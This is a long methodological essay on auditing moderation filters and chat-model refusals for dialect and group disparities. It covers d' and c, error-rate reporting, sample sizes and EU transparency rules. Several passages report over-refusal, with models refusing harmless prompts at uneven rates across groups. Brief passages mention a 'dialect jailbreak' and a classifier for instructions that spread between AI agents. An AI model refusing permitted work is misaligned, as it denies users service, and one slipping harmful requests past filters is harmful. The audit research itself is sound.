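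The model failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times. Only 38 of these were hard refusals, meaning explicit refusals on policy grounds, and 15 of those, the most for any group, came when the user said he was white. The other 1,705 were soft refusals, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Users who said they were Black got 630 soft refusals, on about 29% of their requests. An audit that counted only hard refusals would have found almost no problem and ranked the groups differently.

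The soft refusals are less clearly related to safety. The prompts were unfinished sentences, so a reply requesting the full prompt may mean that the model misinterpreted the task. Haq and Saldías checked 504 responses by hand and confirmed that their keyword filter identified failures to complete the sentence, but this check did not establish why the model failed. They count soft refusals because the user has to ask again whatever the reason, and this is a fair measure of the burden on users. But when calculating d' and c, a reply that misinterprets the task is a different event from a refusal on safety grounds.

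The study also describes a "dialect jailbreak", because refusals were much rarer with dialect instructions than with stated identities. But compared with standard English and no stated identity, African American English got slightly more soft refusals (116 versus 95), while Singlish got fewer (16). The large difference was between stating an identity and not stating one. The study included no harmful requests, so it can't show whether dialect gets dangerous requests past the model's safeguards.

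In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) compared refusals across topics by asking models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Average refusal rates in September 2025 ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model. In the first run with GPT-4.1, 103 of the 166 refusals cited the length of the text, so a topic with long pages could look politically sensitive when it wasn't. The researchers later retried such pages with shortened text, but the model still refused some of them, citing length.

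The study's strength is that it repeats the same requests over time. GPT-4.1's refusals of text related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and changes to the pages can't explain the rise because the researchers used a fixed version of each one. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. It may have been better at recognizing harmless text or just more likely to comply in general, and distinguishing between the two would require testing it on harmful requests.

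### When refusing may be right

Some studies use requests that are hard to label as harmful or harmless. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave 4,900 sentence openings about social groups to GPT-5.2, such as one that named a group and continued with "tends to". GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English and none when they were machine-translated into Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

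Zhang and colleagues regard all 169 as false refusals because the sentence openings were neutral, but some may have prevented a stereotype. The model they used to judge the responses found stereotypes in 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions. Translation quality could also have affected the difference, though they write that it can't have. Native speakers found serious errors in the Swahili, including mistranslated group names, which could have removed whatever triggered a refusal in English.

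Even if every request was harmless, the study measures only FA, which is 3.4% in English and zero in Swahili. The zero could mean that GPT-5.2 recognizes harmless requests more reliably in Swahili, which would be good, or that it is less ready to refuse anything in Swahili, which would be bad. As a rough illustration, suppose it refuses 90% of harmful English requests and distinguishes harmful from harmless requests equally well in both languages. The theory then implies that it would refuse only about a quarter of harmful Swahili requests.

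Kondapally and colleagues asked models to rate the content of 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as stupidity and laziness. Each pair expressed the same meaning in African American and Standard American English. When asked to rate the tweets separately, Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of those in African American English and 39% of those in Standard American English. When asked to rate both tweets of a pair in one prompt, it refused 11% for each dialect.

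One refusal covered both tweets in the prompt, so the two rates had to be equal and don't show that comparing tweets side by side removes a disparity. The refusals usually cited rules against profiling or judging people, which is a reasonable ground for declining to rate how stupid a tweet is, so it is unclear whether the 42% and 39% are over-refusal rates. The study also had no separate set of harmful requests.

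The researchers then trained the model to score both dialects alike, and its refusal rates fell to 5.5% for African American English and 2.9% for Standard American English. The difference shrank slightly, from 3 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio rose from 1.1 to 1.9. The gap between the z values also grew, from 0.08 to 0.30.

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused. The study didn't sort the prompts into harmful and harmless, so the gap could consist of justified refusals, over-refusals or both.

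The measured disparity also depended heavily on how the researchers counted refusals. In a second set of prompts, which asked what action to take, Llama refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. A keyword search that recognized only straight apostrophes missed 20 refusals that spelled "can't" with a curly one. All 20 were about North Koreans, so the ratio fell to 1.15.

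Counting disclaimers as refusals can also hide a gap. In the first set, 28 answers about Americans but only 8 about North Koreans began with a reminder that the model was an AI. With these counted as refusals, the totals for all three models would be 48 of 180 for Americans and 51 of 180 for North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues recommend recording such answers as a third category.

### Testing both kinds of request

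None of these group studies tested clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests together, so none can provide d' and c. Estimating them takes a moderate number of requests. With 200 of each kind per group and refusal rates near 84% and 16%, the 95% margin of error for a difference in c is about 0.21, slightly smaller than the average shift in c between system prompts that put answering first and those that put refusing first.

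The image-prompt audit by Kim and colleagues did test both kinds, but on filters rather than chat models. Its results for NSFW-T are below.

| Dialect | Harmless flagged | Harmful caught | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 1.64 | −0.36 |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 0.87 | −0.28 |

The filter tells harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well in African American English as in Standard American English, but it produces more false positives because it flags more readily. A higher threshold for that dialect could bring the rates at which it flags harmful and harmless prompts close to those for standard prompts. The filter also flags Chicano English more readily, but its d' there is little more than half as high. Even with the same c as for standard prompts, it would wrongly flag about 26% of harmless Chicano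 English prompts and catch only 59% of harmful ones, so it would also have to get better at telling the two apart.

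## How to report a disparity so that readers can judge it

Readers can calculate d' and c for NSFW-T only because Kim and colleagues published both of its error rates for every dialect. An auditor's published results limit which explanations of a gap other people can check later, sometimes after the classifier is no longer available.

### What to publish

1. The threshold, who chose it, and on what data. A gap at a vendor's default is a different finding from a gap at a setting that the platform picked after its own tests. The choice also reflects a view of which mistakes matter most. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that measuring accuracy always involves such value judgments, although people often treat it as purely technical. For a chat model, the system prompt and the rule for counting refusals take the threshold's place.
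2. Both error rates for each group over a range of thresholds, with the one in use marked. A filter that can't read a dialect may have a low false positive rate there and miss most of the abuse.
3. The difference and the ratio between the groups' rates, since they can move in opposite directions as the threshold changes.
4. The source of the test items and their base rate, along with the base rate in real use if anyone knows it. Readers need both to work out how often flags would be right in practice.
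5. The share of items near the threshold that are harmful, for each group. This does most to separate a double standard from a difference in risk distributions. If the service hides its scores, the auditor should name the weaker test used instead.
6. Who labeled the items, whether they know the dialect, and whether they saw the classifier's decisions. Annotators who share the classifier's misunderstandings can make a double standard invisible.
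7. The model's version and the dates of the test.
8. The number of items behind every rate, with an interval.

### Rewriting a vague claim

"The filter over-flags dialect B" could mean that the filter flags more of B's messages than A's, wrongly flags more of B's harmless messages, or flags B's messages at a lower risk of harm. Suppose the auditor drew 1,000 random messages from each of dialects A and B and got the calibrated results from the main example.

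| Threshold | Harmless flagged, A | Harmless flagged, B | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) | Harmful missed, A | Harmful missed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 of 910 | 150 of 815 | 12.4 (9.3 to 15.4) | 3.0 (2.3 to 4.1) | 45 of 90 | 35 of 185 |
| 0.5 (in use) | 13 of 910 | 45 of 815 | 4.1 (2.3 to 5.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 7.1) | 63 of 90 | 80 of 185 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 910 | 5 of 815 | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) | 5.6 (0.7 to 48) | 81 of 90 | 140 of 185 |

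The largest ratio is also the least certain, because it rests on six wrongly flagged messages. A better version of the claim would be:

> At the platform's threshold of 0.5, version 3 of the filter wrongly flagged 5.5% of harmless messages in dialect B and 1.4% in dialect A, in a random sample from March. It missed 43% of harmful messages in B and 70% in A. Speakers of each dialect labeled the messages without seeing the scores. Among messages that scored 0.6, 60% were harmful in each dialect, so the audit found no sign that the filter is stricter on dialect B. With only 30 such messages from A, the audit could not rule out a gap of up to 20 points.

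This is longer than a headline, but it shows a heavier burden on dialect B's harmless writers without implying a cause. With the miscalibrated scores, only 30% of B's messages at a score of 0.6 would be harmful, compared with 60% of A's, so the auditor could also claim that the filter flags dialect B at a lower risk of harm.

### How many items a comparison needs

To compare false positive rates of p₁ and p₂, an auditor needs roughly this many harmless items from each group:

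n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test would detect a true gap of that size four times out of five.

| True false positive rates | Harmless items needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1.4% and 5.5% (groups A and B) | 310 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

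The last row matters most for filters with strict thresholds. A doubling from 1% to 2% could affect many people on a large platform, yet a test with a few hundred items per dialect would usually miss it.

Groups are rarely the same size. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem and covers several error measures. Extra items from a large group can only partly make up for a small one. If the smaller group has the 2% rate and the auditor has fewer than about 1,540 harmless items from it, no number of items from the larger group will give 80% power.

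Testing standard and dialect versions of the same prompts can reduce the sample size an auditor needs. Suppose a filter flags both versions of 1% of prompts and only the dialect version of another 1%. About 780 pairs would then be enough to detect the difference. If the filter's decisions on the two versions were unrelated, pairing would not help, and the auditor would still need about 2,300 pairs.

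Comparing how much harm a classifier misses in each group is harder in real traffic because harmful items are scarce. At the 0.7% base rate that Tonneau and colleagues found for hateful tweets, an auditor would have to read almost 29,000 random tweets per group to find 200 hateful ones. The auditor can read fewer by sampling high-scoring tweets more heavily, as long as they record the sampling rates and weight the results to correct for them.

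### A gap that rests on 58 videos

In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, a November 2026 audit, Subasi and Chudziak show that a large gap can mean little. They rebuilt MTikGuard, a published research classifier for TikTok videos, and found it 94.9% accurate on 790 clips. They split the clips into Vietnamese, English and a third group in which the software did not confidently detect a language.

| Detected language | Safe clips wrongly flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
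|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 14 of 142 | 9.9% | 6.0% to 15.9% |
| English | 4 of 46 | 8.7% | 3.4% to 20.3% |
| None | 2 of 12 | 16.7% | 4.7% to 44.8% |

The largest gap, 7.97 percentage points, is between clips with no detected language and English clips. It is based on only 58 safe clips, and it would have reversed direction if the classifier had passed one more of the 12 in the smaller group. The p-value was 0.59, so chance could easily have produced a gap this large.

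The lack of statistical significance doesn't show that the classifier treats the groups equally. In simulations, the comparison had a power of about 11%, so if the true rates matched the observed ones, the test would miss the gap about nine times in ten. To reach 80% power with so few clips, the true rate in the smallest group would have to be 45% to 50%. Subasi and Chudziak required a gap to be at least 5 points and statistically significant before calling it real, and this one met only the first condition.

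They used Wilson intervals, which work better for small counts than the usual formula. If the classifier had flagged none of the 12 clips, the usual formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would be 0% to 24%. Some groups are too small for any realistic result to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) recommends calculating in advance how extreme a group's rate would have to be to reach significance. With 12 items and a known overall rate of 10%, a group would need at least 4 flags, or 33%, in an exact one-sided test.

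Subasi and Chudziak also looked for disparities before the final decision, where they could use all 790 clips. MTikGuard combines a transcript of the speech with any on-screen text and keeps only the first 64 word pieces, the fragments that language models split text into. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for English, mainly because Vietnamese needs more word pieces for the same number of characters. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.042 after correction). A test on the model's internal features also showed that the part that processes text strongly encodes a clip's language.

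Testing earlier stages is a good way to find something worth fixing, since changing a text limit is much easier than retraining a model, but it provides weak evidence about wrongful flags. The Vietnamese and English false positive rates differed by only 1.2 points, and removing either the speech or the on-screen text changed each group's error rates by at most about two points. The lost text may therefore have little effect on decisions. Subasi and Chudziak didn't test this by retraining the classifier with a higher limit.

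### Many groups, many comparisons

An auditor who makes enough comparisons will find a gap somewhere. If six independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. With 30 such tests (five dialects × three filters × two kinds of error), it is 79%.

Subasi and Chudziak corrected for multiple tests with the Holm method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With six tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of at least one false finding at 5% or less. For long lists of groups, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses a less strict procedure that limits the expected share of false findings among the groups it flags. With either method, the report should list every comparison made, including those with no significant difference.

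Rankings can also show gaps that come from sampling alone. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. The best and worst languages still differed by an average of 9.2 points with 100 test cases per language, and 4.6 points with 400. When the true gap was 10 points, bootstrap intervals, the usual kind for such a gap, contained it only 64% to 76% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

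They recommend shuffling the outcomes among the languages many times, keeping each language's number of cases fixed, to measure how large a gap chance alone produces. For the larger Qwen3Guard model, the gap in wrongly flagged look-alikes was 11.2 points, while chance would produce about 11.6. The low figure for Hindi mentioned earlier is therefore not by itself evidence of lenient treatment. The gap in missed implicit hate was 68.6 points, far above the 23.5 expected from chance.

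A test suite built from templates contains less information than the same number of independently written cases. Each language had about 140 cases of implicit hate but only about 20 templates, and cases from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Allowing for this made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large. The auditor should therefore report the number of templates or writers as well as the number of cases.

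### Choosing the threshold and counting at it

An auditor who tries many thresholds and reports the one with the largest gap is also making many comparisons. The simplest protection is to name the main threshold, usually the one in use, before looking at the results, and to present the others as a check.

Setting a threshold to reach a target error rate requires separate data, and even then the target may not hold. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, studied DonkeyRail, a classifier that compares an agent's reply with the records the agent has read and is meant to detect instructions that copy themselves from one AI agent to the next. Xiao set a threshold that could flag at most 3 of 192 legitimate replies, and it flagged none. On 192 legitimate replies built from new templates and record formats, the same rule flagged 15 for GPT-6 Luna and 69 for GPT-6.1 Sol. An auditor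 who reported only the first set would have described the classifier as almost free of false positives.

Xiao also found an error in how DonkeyRail's public code calculated its rates. In the simplest case, a classifier gave every item one of two scores. At a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%, but the code reported 50%. No item scored exactly 0.5, so the code estimated the rate by drawing a straight line between the results at the two nearest thresholds it had. The classifier flags everything at the lower threshold and 1.5% at the higher one, and 0.5 lies about halfway between them.

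A real classifier's false positive rate jumps when the threshold passes an item's score and stays flat between scores, rather than changing smoothly like this. Direct counting changed this rate in 19 of the 21 published versions of the classifier, though often by less. For the version that used three measures of similarity, the rate was 1.9% instead of 2.2%.

The same mistake would distort a comparison between groups. In the main example, no message scores between 0.3 and 0.6. Drawing a straight line between the rates at those two thresholds would give false positive rates at 0.5 of 3.0% for group A and 9.8% for group B, a gap of 6.8 points. The correct rates are 1.4% and 5.5%, a gap of 4.1 points. Publishing the counts, such as 45 of 815, makes such errors easy to spot. Xiao could correct DonkeyRail's figures because its developers had released the code and test data.

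### Perspective and the need for stored scores

Perspective API will go out of service after December 31, 2026, and auditors will then be unable to repeat measurements made with it. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the API.

Comparing results over time was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model repeatedly without giving researchers version numbers or a full record of changes. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring the outputs of 37 language models also changed the models'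 toxicity ranking.

The effect of an unrecorded classifier update could easily be mistaken for a disparity. If a researcher scored one dialect in January and another in June, a gap between them might come entirely from retraining in between. Scoring all groups within a few days, in mixed order, largely avoids this problem.

Scores are also more useful than decisions. If a study kept only "toxic" or "not toxic" at a threshold of 0.7, readers can't tell whether its gap would have reversed at 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues say that researchers often don't report their threshold. They advise saving Perspective's scores before the closure, along with the date of each query, the threshold, and the version where available. They have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, with record identifiers in place of the texts. After the closure, researchers will still be able to use those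 scores to make comparisons at other thresholds, but they won't be able to test a newly written dialect version of an old sentence.

The problem will remain after Perspective is gone. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model behind OpenAI's "omni-moderation-latest" name can change. They recommend that new projects use open models with fixed versions. An auditor who has to test a closed service because it is used to moderate people's posts could keep the raw scores and score the same small set of texts each time, which would at least show when the model had changed.

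### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) objected that "accuracy" was vague and that the law didn't specify which data or whose judgments to use. Plain accuracy is also a poor measure when harm is rare. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, a filter that flags nothing is 99.3% accurate.

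The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made the duty more precise. For each moderation system, a platform must report accuracy, precision and recall (the true positive rate). The largest platforms must break the indicators down by official EU language. They should also describe how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories, but only "where possible". The false positive rate appears only in a list of optional examples. Platforms must explain how they calculate the indicators and describe the parameters of their automated tools, which could include thresholds. The instructions for these entries don't mention sample sizes or intervals.

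The required numbers can reveal more than they seem to. If a platform measures all three on one representative sample, a reader can calculate the base rate:

p = (1 − accuracy) / [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

For group B, accuracy is 87.5%, precision is 70% and recall is 56.8%, which together imply a base rate of 18.5%. Chouldechova's identity then gives a false positive rate of 5.5%. This calculation fails if the platform checks only content it has removed, because accuracy then equals precision, and recall is unknown since nobody has looked for the harmful content that the system missed.

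The first reports in the new format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The figures that reach the public can still be very coarse. For example, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports TikTok's claim that it later confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions as accurate. This figure is a kind of precision, so on its own it doesn't show what share of harmless posts TikTok removes, how much harm it misses, or how either varies by language.

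Even a complete breakdown by official language would miss many of the disparities discussed so far. All dialects of English would share one row, and a single figure for German would hide that classifiers detect harm less well in Bavarian. Languages such as Arabic and Turkish would have no row, although many people in the EU write in them.

The rules on corrections are better. Platforms must keep old versions of their reports public for at least five years and explain any changes. Snap, for example, kept its February original available when it published its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on April 1. However, these rules don't cover versions of the classifier.

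Documentation from AI developers can give even less detail. OpenAI's 2026 document on its moderation model, discussed earlier, has no error rates by group. A system card, the document many developers publish with a new model, could give false positive and false negative rates for each major language and dialect at a few thresholds. For a chat model, it could give refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests under a few typical system prompts.

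### Could fuller reports do harm?

Publishing detailed figures could help people evade filters, but the risk depends on which figures are published. Knowing that a platform's threshold is 0.5 is of little use to someone who can't see the scores, and services that return scores already let customers test any wording. Error rates averaged over thousands of messages don't show which insult will get through.

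Miss rates by language are more sensitive to publish. Reporting that a filter misses 77% of implicit hate in romanized Hindi shows abusers where it is weak. But determined abusers can discover this by posting, while the people they target and the regulator may have no other way to learn how poor the protection is. Withholding the rates indefinitely therefore mostly protects the platform. The platform could instead delay publication briefly while it improves the filter or adds human reviewers, and share individual test items and scores only with vetted researchers.

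The other worry is that companies will use the extra statistics to explain away every gap. A company could answer any complaint about false positives by asserting that the group sends more borderline messages. Sometimes that will be true, as it is for groups A and B. Fuller reporting lets readers test this explanation. If it accounts for the gap, messages with the same score should be harmful equally often in both groups, and in the miscalibrated variant they are not.

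That safeguard fails if the company controls the evidence, because it could choose a favorable sample or use annotators who make the same errors on the dialect as the classifier. The figures near the threshold are much more trustworthy when an outside auditor draws the sample and speakers of the dialect label it.

Strict reporting standards could keep people with fewer resources from publishing the disparities they find. A community group that has collected 200 removed posts can't supply 2,300 harmless items per dialect or the classifier's scores. It can still publish its counts, explain how it found the posts, and say which explanations it couldn't test. The platform has the classifier's scores, so it should have to produce them if it wants to dispute the finding.
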